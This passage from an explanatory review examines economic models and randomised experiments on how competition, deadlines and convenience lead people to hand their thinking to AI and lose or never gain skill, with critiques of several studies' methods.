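- The gain arrives before any harm from lost skill, or the harm falls on somebody else.
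- Customers and investors move quickly to the more successful firm, and no law, liability rule or customer preference holds them back.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Competition spreads delegation only while delegation raises profit. In a domain's cyborg period, when people and AI together outperform either alone, a forecasting firm that outsources everything to AI produces worse forecasts than a rival that still employs analysts. If the best firms delegate 60% of their work, competition should pull firms that delegate more back toward 60%. The premise holds in the AI period, but by then AI is better than people, and competition only speeds up a change that would have happened anyway.

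Competition does separate damage when the third premise holds and the harm comes late. In Caosun and Aral's simple case, output stays above its old level for years before lost skill pulls it below. A rival that kept its staff in practice would eventually win if it survived those years. Its survival depends on how fast customers leave compared with how fast skill fades, and the verbal argument includes neither rate.

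### What a firm gains from a fallback

A firm may have its own reasons to keep people in practice. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, the AI does the task better than the worker when it functions, but it sometimes fails and the worker must do the task alone. The paper separates two kinds of progress that people often conflate: *capability*, how good the AI's output is when it functions, and *reliability*, how often it functions.

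The firm chooses *engagement*, the part of the work that it routes through the worker. With the worker's skill as $S$, the AI's capability as $A$, engagement as $h$ and the chance of failure as $\pi$, skill in the next period is

$$S + (1-\pi)\big[h(\phi\pi+\gamma)-\gamma\big](A-S)$$

The number $\gamma$ is the speed at which skill erodes when the worker leaves the task to the AI, and $\phi$ is the speed at which she learns when the firm keeps her engaged. The equation applies to workers less skilled than the AI. Setting the bracket to zero gives the engagement that just preserves her skill:

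$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\phi\pi}$$

In one of the paper's illustrations, with $\gamma$ at 0.3 and $\phi$ at 0.5, the required engagement is 63% when the AI fails 35% of the time, 92% when it fails 5% of the time, and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony. As failures become rare, the worker gets less practice from them, so the firm must give up more of the AI's advantage to maintain her skill.

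In the model, a firm that has no rivals for its workers and looks two periods ahead engages a worker in the first period so that she can step in during the second. It engages the least-skilled workers most because they have the most to learn, so each hour of practice adds more skill. Their improvement also adds less to the wage bill, because pay rises more steeply at higher skill levels. The firm raises each worker's skill only to the level she needs to act as a fallback.

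Higher future reliability lowers this investment, because a firm that expects few failures has less use for a fallback. Future capability has no effect on it, because a more capable AI produces more only when it works, and the worker's skill matters in the second period only when the AI fails. In this model, firms therefore drop their people as AI becomes more reliable, contrary to the common prediction that they will do so as it becomes more capable.

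### Workers who can leave

An analyst who learns to forecast at one drinks company can take the skill to a rival. Gary Becker's 1962 analysis of training, which *Managing the Human Fallback* uses as its starting point, explains who pays for such a skill. Once a worker has it, any employer will pay her more, so the firm that trained her must match that wage and can't recover the cost of training. In a competitive market, the firm therefore won't bear that cost. The worker pays by accepting lower wages while she trains, and she earns the higher wage afterward. Firm and worker share the cost only when the skill is useless elsewhere.

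If Becker is right, analysts could in principle still get practice with the AI switched off, even from reluctant employers, by accepting lower starting pay. But many large employers set pay by salary bands and market benchmarks, which leaves little room for such a bargain. *Managing the Human Fallback* therefore assumes that two identical firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so each can attract workers only by offering a job that teaches them more. The main results hold in a numerical check that also lets firms pay bonuses.

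Competition for workers gives firms a second reason to keep people engaged, even in the final period, when a firm without rivals would hand everything to the AI. But under this competition, firms favour the most skilled of the workers below the AI's level. Engaging them reduces output less, because they are nearly as good as the AI, and extra skill is worth more to them in future wages. The paper proves this for a band of workers just below the AI's level, under an added condition on wages. In one calibration, the band covers about 73% of the range.

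In the model, labour-market competition protects workers who are already skilled. They can displace the least-skilled workers, whom a firm without rivals would have trained as its fallback. This would reduce deskilling among experts but increase never-skilling among juniors. However, the model has only two periods, so it does not cover a whole career.

Capability and reliability also affect engagement differently once workers can leave. Greater capability now raises engagement, because a worker learns more from a system that is further ahead of her. This assumes, as in the equation above, that learning grows in proportion to the gap $A-S$, but a real analyst may learn little from a system whose reasoning she can't follow. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement, and in the paper's example engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Employers are unlikely to deploy many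 systems that fail that often. With a dependable AI, further gains in reliability reduce engagement even when firms compete for staff.

Whether mobility protects skill overall depends on how much workers care about what a job teaches them. If they care little, the paper proves that firms engage them less than a firm without rivals would, as Becker's argument suggests. If they care a lot, examples show that other outcomes are possible. In one example, neither firm engages a worker in the first period, but both engage her fully in the second, because doing so then attracts recruits immediately and there is no later period in which a rival could benefit.

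In another example, two identical firms choose opposite strategies. One engages its workers fully, while the other leaves everything to the AI and later hires from the pool of skilled workers the first has created. The second firm earns more per worker, 7.73 against 7.47, but the first still prefers to keep developing skills because they would be scarcer for both firms if it stopped. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so it shows that such a split is possible but is weak evidence of how common it would be.

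### When AI-assisted work looks alike

Rivals can also slow the handover by using the same tools. If every drinks company asks an AI for a summer slogan, the slogans may resemble each other, and one that a person wrote alone stands out. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, set this force against the loss of skill. In their game, each person either works alone or relies on AI. The payoffs are

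$$\text{alone: } b_h S \qquad\qquad \text{with AI: } b_a - c\,x$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of people who rely on AI. A fully skilled person's own work is worth $b_h$, and AI-assisted work is worth $b_a$ when nobody else uses AI. The *crowding cost* $c$ is how much of $b_a$ disappears when everybody uses AI. Skill rises toward 1 in people who work alone and falls toward a floor $\eta$ in people who rely on AI. People occasionally compare themselves with a random other person and tend to copy whoever earns more. They also sometimes switch at random.

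In the simplest version, average skill settles at $1-(1-\eta)x$, and the advantage of relying on AI becomes

$$b_a - b_h + \big[b_h(1-\eta) - c\big]x$$

If the bracket is positive, each new AI user lowers the general level of skill by more than crowding lowers the value of AI-assisted work. AI use then reinforces itself, and for a range of values of $b_a$ the population has two steady states, one with little AI use and high skill and one with much AI use and low skill. If the bracket is negative, AI becomes less attractive as it spreads, so some people keep working alone as long as the AI's advantage is not too large.

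With $b_h$ at 1, $\eta$ at 0 and $c$ at 0.25, skill loss strongly dominates. As AI improves, the population stays in the skilled state until $b_a$ reaches about 0.93, then tips into heavy AI use. It would tip back only if $b_a$ fell to about 0.33. When $b_a$ is 0.6, both states are stable. A person earns about 1 in the skilled state and about 0.35 in the heavy-use state, but nobody in the heavy-use state gains by leaving, because they have lost their skill.

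With the crowding penalty $c$ at 1.2 and $b_a$ at 1.1, crowding prevents lock-in, and half the population works alone. If relying on AI destroys skill completely, the penalty must exceed the whole value of skilled independent work to prevent lock-in. If AI users keep 70% of full skill, a penalty of 0.3 is enough. Keeping people in practice while they use AI therefore preserves their skill and also lets competition on originality prevent lock-in at a much lower penalty.

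The simplest version exaggerates lock-in, however. It treats everyone as having average skill, while people who work alone stay in practice and are better than average. Frigerio and colleagues show that this divides the force of skill loss by $1+\rho$, where

$$\rho = 0.69 \times \frac{\text{how long people keep to one way of working}}{\text{time for unpractised skill to fall by half}}$$

They put the time in the denominator at weeks to months for cognitive skills. At two months, with the crowding cost still at 0.25, $\rho$ is about 0.08 if people reconsider every week, and lock-in is nearly as strong as before. If people keep to their choice for a year, $\rho$ is about 4 and lock-in disappears, but the population then divides into people with nearly full skill and people with almost none. In simulations in which about 40% of people relied on AI, average skill was close to 0.60 whether everyone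 had middling skill or the population had split, so an average from a workplace survey could hide the difference.

In this model, making AI output more varied, a common suggestion for improving AI, makes heavy use harder to reverse. More varied output lowers the crowding cost, which is what AI users lose by resembling each other. When that cost falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and $\rho$ is 1, the population tips into heavy use at almost the same point (0.95 instead of 0.96), but the point at which it tips back falls from 0.79 to 0.65. Frigerio and colleagues don't conclude that uniform output is desirable, since variety has value of its own.

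The crowding force applies mainly to slogans, stories and research ideas, which lose value when they resemble a competitor's. An accurate demand forecast loses much less value when a rival has one too. The game also assumes that AI-assisted work is equally good whatever the user's skill, which rules out coupled modelling. It therefore leaves out people who question and revise an AI's slogans and might produce work that is both skilled and distinctive.

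### Shared knowledge as a by-product

In the free-rider example, one firm benefits from practice that another has paid for. The same problem is much larger when what people learn becomes common knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which each person needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. In the model, knowing the case is worthless without the general knowledge.

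A person who works on a case learns about it and adds a little to what everyone knows. For example, a software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug repairs her own system, and a write-up of the solution helps thousands of others. Her benefit from the write-up is tiny, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. The AI in the model gives advice only about the particular case. The better this advice, the less she gains by working the case out herself, and the less she adds to general knowledge.

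Let $X$ measure how precisely the community knows the general facts. It changes from one generation to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

Each of $I$ people who share their knowledge puts in effort $e$, and each unit of effort adds $\lambda$. The term $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes each period, which makes old knowledge less accurate. Without new effort, $X$ shrinks toward zero.

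General knowledge also makes effort more worthwhile, since understanding a patient's symptoms helps only a doctor who understands the disease. A fall in knowledge therefore lowers effort, which lowers knowledge further. Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the *elasticity of effort*, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

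The threshold is 4 because of how effort scales when knowledge is already scarce. Maintaining a small stock $X$ takes effort proportional to $X^2$, so half the stock needs a quarter of the effort. People choose effort proportional to $X^{E/2}$, where $E$ is the elasticity, and the two exponents are equal when $E = 4$. At an elasticity of 2, halving the stock halves their effort, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. At an elasticity of 6, their effort drops to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps falling.

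Below an elasticity of 4, better AI reduces general knowledge, but there is no tipping point. Above 4, a community can settle at a high level of general knowledge or at none, depending on how much it starts with. As the AI's advice becomes more accurate, the community needs more initial knowledge to avoid losing it all, and beyond a certain accuracy it loses it all from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues call this *knowledge collapse*, where the advice remains excellent but nobody knows enough to benefit from it.

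In the model, each person who relies on the AI is better off for doing so, given what everyone else does, but later generations are harmed. The drift happens because the AI is accurate and people want to save effort, even though nobody loses a customer or a job by working without it. Competition would probably make the drift worse, because a firm whose engineers publish their solutions also helps its rivals, but the equations don't include this effect.

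Under a mild condition on what people know about their own case without effort, welfare rises with the AI's accuracy to a single peak, as people make better decisions, and then falls as general knowledge declines. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds noise to the AI's advice. Under their best policy, the regulator first suppresses the advice until general knowledge has recovered past the tipping point, then permits it permanently at the accuracy that maximizes welfare. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents both phases as necessary, but in the original paper the first is unnecessary if the community starts with enough knowledge.

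The case for the moratorium also depends on how the regulator measures welfare. The paper averages welfare over an infinite future, so the losses of people who live through a moratorium of any finite length have no weight. The permanent cap is also risky in very large communities, where the best accuracy approaches a fraction $E/(E+1)$ of the accuracy that causes collapse. If the elasticity $E$ is above 4, that fraction is more than 80%, so a regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot by a quarter would cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent.

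Better sharing of knowledge is a safer remedy because, in the model, it always raises both knowledge and welfare. But it only modestly reduces the danger that accurate advice will make knowledge collapse. In large communities, the level of accuracy that causes collapse grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share, so a community would have to grow from a thousand people to a million to tolerate advice twice as accurate.

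### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people undersupply shared knowledge but doubt that this leads to collapse. Their most important objection concerns the elasticity of effort, or how much people's effort to learn responds to good AI advice. Nobody has measured it, and the model uses a single value even though it varies across the economy. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning because licences, liability and reputation require it, so their effort may respond little. The MIT Stone Center likewise expects AI to erode knowledge in professions with mandatory training but not eliminate it.

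The threshold also depends on the assumed link between people's effort and their contributions to general knowledge. In an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, contributions can fall less than proportionally when effort falls. If halving effort cuts contributions by only about 30%, the critical elasticity rises from 4 to 8, so collapse requires an even sharper response from people.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has added many of them to what biologists know. An AI could also help an engineer turn a quick repair into clear documentation, so that less effort yields more shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in another extension of their model, where AI-generated data adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period. Some knowledge then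 remains in the collapsed state, but more accurate advice still lowers the total. That result depends on the amount being fixed. If the same progress that improves advice also speeds up discovery, general knowledge could rise.

A third objection is that the model's two kinds of knowledge are fixed, so it includes the skills that AI erodes but leaves out new ones. Kallel and El Louadi credit this point to earlier commentary by Cordasco and Galiani. They also recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make people forgetful. Earlier false alarms justify some doubt about new warnings, but as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, writing stored the results of reasoning, while current AI can do the reasoning.

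Their last objection is that competition makes the policy hard to adopt. A developer that made its product less accurate on its own would lose its users to rivals. A global cap on accuracy would also need agreement between countries that compete over AI. Rules for single professions look more feasible.

The existing evidence cannot settle the dispute. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop fits the model, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that the reasoning may only have moved to private chats. They suggest comparing firms that adopt AI at different times to measure how much adoption reduces public contributions. Such a study would cover only a year or two, while collapse depends on how people respond over decades.

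Another test they propose is less useful. They expect AI advice to get worse in fields where shared knowledge has declined, because AI systems learn from that knowledge, and they call this the model's most distinctive prediction. But it follows only from their simplified version of the model. In the original equations the AI's accuracy is fixed, so a collapse would appear in people's decisions, not in the quality of the AI's advice.

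### Lost jobs and lost demand

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a related failure in which firms automate more than is good for them as a group. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and much of that spending would have gone to other firms. Suppose ten companies share a market equally. Replacing one worker saves a company $30,000 a year, but the worker's reduced spending costs the ten companies a combined $40,000 in profit. The company bears only $4,000 of this loss, so it replaces the worker. If all ten do the same, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000. A single company serving the whole market would keep the worker because it would bear the full $40,000 loss.

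More rivals make this problem worse, because each bears a smaller share of the damage. But the argument is about jobs and demand, which don't show how much thinking people have handed to AI. An analyst may stop thinking about her forecasts without losing her job, and losing it may not make her any less skilled.

### Tasks that resist automation

Several economists expect people to remain valuable for a long time because most work consists of tasks that depend on each other. In Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), a product's value is the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, so one task done badly can ruin the whole product. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the theory to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), adding that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others.

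Suppose an analyst has four hours to produce a forecast that consists of four tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the forecast is the product of the four qualities. Working alone, she gives each task one hour, and the value is 1. If an AI does three of the tasks at a quality of 1, she can spend all four hours on the last, and the value rises to 4. If the AI also did the last task at a quality of 1, the value would fall back to 1. Apart from saving her wage, her employer gains by replacing her only if the AI's quality on that task exceeds 4.

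If the analyst divides her hours equally among the tasks she keeps, the forecast is worth about 2.4 with one task delegated, 4 with two or three, and 1 with all four. A rival that outsourced the last task too early would be selling forecasts worth 1 against forecasts worth 4, so competition favours the analyst. The second premise of the selection argument therefore fails in this example.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a similar argument about economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the slowly improving tasks *weak links*. If a job consists of ten tasks of equal length and machines do nine of them instantly, output per hour can rise at most tenfold, because the tenth task still takes as long as before. The person who does that task becomes more valuable as the other nine get cheaper.

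The protection lasts only until the last task is automated. In the example, the analyst's contribution shrinks steadily as the AI's quality on that task rises from 1 to 4, but her job stays the same. Once the quality passes 4, she loses the whole job. The handover would be sudden, after years of no apparent change, even though the AI improved steadily. How long it takes depends on whether some task remains hard to automate, which is an input to O-ring models. A task could also stay with a person because the law or customers require it, in which case the AI's quality would not matter.

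A worker can also remain valuable without remaining skilled at the whole job. If the AI fails at one of its three tasks, an analyst who has only telephoned hotels for years may be unable to take over, and that failure is expensive because of the same multiplication that made her valuable. Her employer would need to pay for practice on tasks she no longer does, which brings back the question of who bears the cost.

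Apart from lost demand, each force in the table bears directly on how much thinking people hand over or on the skill they keep.

| Force | Direction | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of firms that delegate more | Speeds up the handover | Further delegation still raises profit, and any harm comes late or falls on others |
| Selection against firms that delegate too much | Slows it | People still improve the result, and customers notice soon |
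| A firm's need for a fallback | Slows it, most for the least-skilled workers | The AI fails often enough to justify the cost |
| Competition for workers | Slows it, most for skilled workers just below the AI's level | Workers choose employers largely by what they will learn |
| Portable skill | Speeds it up | Workers care little about what a job teaches, so the firm that trains them gains little |
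| Skill loss with imitation | Speeds it up and makes it hard to reverse | Skill loss outweighs crowding, and people often change how they work |
| Crowding of similar AI output | Slows it | Originality pays, and AI users keep much of their skill |
| Unrewarded contributions to shared knowledge | Speeds it up, possibly to collapse | Effort responds very strongly to its reward, and AI advice is accurate |
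| Lost consumer demand | Speeds up job cuts, with no direct effect on skill | Rivals bear most of the lost demand |
| Tasks that resist automation | Slow it, then allow a sudden handover | At least one essential task is still better done by a person |

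## Experiments on skill after AI use, and on the effect of time pressure

Most models of how people hand their thinking over to AI, whether or not they include competition, assume that these people learn less or forget more. Since 2024, researchers have tested this assumption in randomised experiments. Hardly any of these experiments involve competition, so they mainly show how much convenience alone can lower skill.

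### Why researchers take the AI away

In the basic design, researchers give a randomly chosen group access to an AI while everyone practises the same task, then remove the AI and test everybody unaided. A test taken with the AI wouldn't measure a person's own skill, because the score would also depend on the AI.

Assigning AI help at random matters because people who ask for help may differ from people who don't. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants could request AI help in the middle phase and then worked alone. Those who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute in the last phase, against 3.86 for those who had not. They may have practiced less because of the help, or slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for it. Either way, they did better with the AI than they could alone.

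The largest gap between assisted and unaided results comes from high-school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students. Some practised without AI, some used a plain GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some used a guided tutor built on the same model. The tutor gave hints without giving the answer directly, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The AI sessions made up about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. The table shows the main results from the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, rescaled so that the students without AI score 100.

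| Practice | Practice problems solved | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Guided tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Practice scores alone would have misled a teacher. They were much higher with both chatbots, but students who used the plain one learned less than students without AI. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to students using it as a crutch. The guided tutor prevented the loss, but its users learned no more than students without AI, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

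In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, learning depends on the share of tasks that people do themselves. The tutor result suggests that the kind of help matters too, since students who got a lot of help learned as much as students who got none. The 17% loss is a shortfall compared with classmates, so it is evidence of never-skilling, and only for the topics in those sessions. It doesn't show that students forgot mathematics they already knew.

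### Programmers, online workers and undergraduates

Adults learning something new for their work can fall behind in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full, correct code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

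The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three quarters of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the AI probably learned this skill during the tasks, where they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The gap matters because anyone who supervises AI-written code as a fallback must be able to find its errors.

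Developers with the AI were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and 4 of the 26 without it did not. Some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant. The experiment does not show that AI makes its users slower or dumber, though Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that people treat the paper as proof of both. The two groups took about equally long, and the quiz covered only one library that people had first encountered within the past hour.

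It is also unclear how junior these developers were. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes them as mostly junior, but the paper's figures show that more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three much larger but shorter experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Some had a GPT-5-based assistant in a sidebar. The assistant had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the result just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everybody solved three more problems. People who had used the AI got 57% of these right, compared with 74% for the others.

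Part of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could have the AI solve the problems for them. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more of its weakest members.

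Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with a short test before anyone had AI, and used it to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar showing solutions that people had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost access to AI. The AI group got 71% right and the comparison group 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The 6-point gap is the more reliable figure for fractions. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the comparison group 89%, but only 168 people remained in the analysis.

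In Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and half had to work without any AI assistant. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group got 68.5%.

Barcaui also claims that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the experiment can't show this because there was no test right after the presentations. The ChatGPT users may have learned less to begin with. Without that test, the paper's forgetting curves just start both groups at 100% and fall to their scores on day 45. Each student was also assigned only one topic while the test covered all of them, so it is unclear how much of the test concerned material a student had prepared.

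Nobody checked whether Barcaui's students in the group without ChatGPT actually avoided it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. If some of Barcaui's students did the same, the real difference between working with and without AI is probably larger than 11 points.

Other experiments find no loss, and at least one finds a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. It also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision. Students who could use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test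 taken without it, and most of this advantage remained after a week.

Contractor and Reyes set a time limit on the assignment, which may explain part of the contrast with Barcaui. Barcaui's students could finish early, and those who used ChatGPT spent an average of 3.2 hours on the work, while the others spent 5.8. Students who have to fill a fixed session may instead use the time the AI saves them to understand more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

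### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

How people use AI seems to matter at least as much as whether they have it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants who had AI and grouped them by what they asked it for.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Start with questions, then hand over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
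| Have the AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Ask only about concepts and write the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Ask for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Have the AI write the code, then ask questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last row handed over as much of the code as those in the first row but did far better on the quiz. Measuring delegation by lines of code would not distinguish the two groups. Of the six approaches, repeatedly asking the AI to fix errors looks most like cooperation, but the people who did this learned least and took longest.

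Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people in the second fractions experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without the AI. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the AI generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it.

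These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main results. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, but people chose how to use it. A developer who asks about concepts may be more curious, or may already know more, than one who pastes in finished code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* puts such experiments in a separate tier for this reason.

Liu and colleagues' data show how strong this self-selection can be. Some people had access to the AI but reported never using it. They later solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group without access, though both groups had practised in nearly the same way. The AI can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups' scores on a short initial test did not differ significantly. Self-selection probably also explains some of the poor results among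 people who asked for answers. To find out how much, experimenters would have to randomly assign how people use AI, as Bastani and colleagues did by giving some students a chatbot that withheld answers.

### Giving up, and what brain measurements add

Adults don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so if people in Liu and colleagues' experiments did worse after using AI, they must have missed practice that the others got or tried less hard.

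People in the experiments could skip problems, and how often they did so is a rough measure of effort. In the first fractions experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, and the others skipped 11%. In the reading experiment, the figures were 8% and 1%. In the larger and better-controlled fractions experiment, they were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

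Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by skipping questions. Someone whose job depends on the result might keep going even if the work felt harder. But many people practise under similar conditions. For example, an analyst who redoes a forecast by hand just to stay in training isn't paid more for getting it right.

In a better-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. According to *PAUSE* (2026), people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of this persisted when they later wrote without AI. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive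 debt".

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that only 18 of the 54 people took part in the last session. The claim about lasting effects depends on that session. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of its results.

Connectivity in an EEG means that signals from different parts of the scalp rise and fall together. It can show that people's brains work differently when ChatGPT composes the sentences, as expected, but not that they have become worse writers. Low activity during a task may mean that someone isn't trying, or that practice has made the task easy. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to have people write without AI and score the essays, and those scores would measure skill without the EEG. The finding about recall is more informative, but people may forget an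 essay that they barely wrote and still be able to write a good one later.

### Over-use without rivals

Most of these experiments are too short to show whether people hand over more as time goes on, but a chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues (2025) was long enough. Poulidis's *Research platform overview* describes a 12-week training programme on an app with games against a chess engine, quizzes and test games. Everyone received the same automatic tips from an AI, and one group could also ask for more help at any time, including help that revealed the solution. Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) reports that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and that about half were 18 or younger.

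Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that players who received only automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for help improved by 30%. Both groups had AI, so the difference comes from who decided when players got help.

According to INSEAD Knowledge, a magazine of the business school where Poulidis is a doctoral student, the players who could ask for help knew they were relying on it too much, and still used it more as the weeks went by. This is drift in the sense of a rising delegation share, but competition doesn't explain it, because the members trained at home against a machine and asking for a solution gave them no advantage over anyone else. The AI's strength may have made its help more tempting, but chess players practise in order to play without it. Convenience is the most natural explanation.

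The result casts some doubt on the idea that people would delegate less if they knew what it did to them. In Caosun and Aral's model, an informed person can still choose to delegate because she cares more about the present than the future. The chess players may have been like that, or they may have regretted each request and still made the next one. Setting themselves a limit in advance would help only in the second case.

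Liu and colleagues suggest that each use of AI could make the next more attractive, because people get used to tasks being finished in seconds and working alone starts to feel slow and tiring. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people delegate more because the AI's results look better than theirs, but the effect Liu and colleagues describe could occur even if people's skill had not changed. None of Liu and colleagues' three experiments tests for this effect, since each lasted only about 15 minutes.

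### What a deadline changes

Competition often leaves people short of time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied this kind of pressure with 393 people. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for an end to lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, errors and repetition.

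In a pilot study without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. The researchers therefore gave half the participants 10 minutes, which felt rushed, and the other half 30 minutes. They also varied when people could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that had access to all the documents. The table gives the average essay scores.

| Access to the AI | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
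| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the AI from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30. Zhi and colleagues call this a reversal. The overall pattern is very unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for differences between individual groups is weaker. With 10 minutes, people who had the AI from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it late, but not significantly higher than those who had no AI. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly.

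Extra time had a clearer effect. It added three to four points for people who began on their own and only about one point for people who had the AI from the start. Those who had the AI only in the first third then had 20 minutes without it. Compared with the essays of rushed people who had the same access, theirs contained only about 0.3 more arguments that the AI had not given them. For people who began on their own, extra time added about two such arguments. Those who had the AI first seem to have settled early on the picture it gave them.

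Memory followed a similar pattern. With 30 minutes for the task, people without AI scored 2.99 out of 7 on recalling the main idea of each document, and people with constant access scored 2.03. With 10 minutes, every group scored about 2. A tight deadline therefore hides this drawback of using AI, because people who work alone don't have time to learn much either. A manager who compared the rushed groups would find that the AI users wrote slightly better essays and remembered about as much as everyone else.

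People would probably not have noticed the difference. Their ratings of their own critical thinking afterwards barely varied with their access to AI.

People who had 30 minutes and got the AI only at the end came closest to coupled modelling, because they formed their own view first and then revised it in response to the AI. They gave as many arguments as people without AI, but their arguments were less one-sided. Eight of them had at first argued only against the company's offer. After using the AI, they added an average of about two arguments in its favour, all of which the AI had also raised. With 10 minutes, people who got the AI only at the end wrote the worst essays of any group, so a tight deadline gives people a reason to avoid what is otherwise the most promising way of working with AI.

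This is some support for the claim that pressure favours early delegation, but it is indirect because the researchers decided when people had access to AI and didn't measure whether a deadline makes people choose to delegate more. They also didn't test how well people could judge a new case without AI afterwards.

### Pressure from rivals

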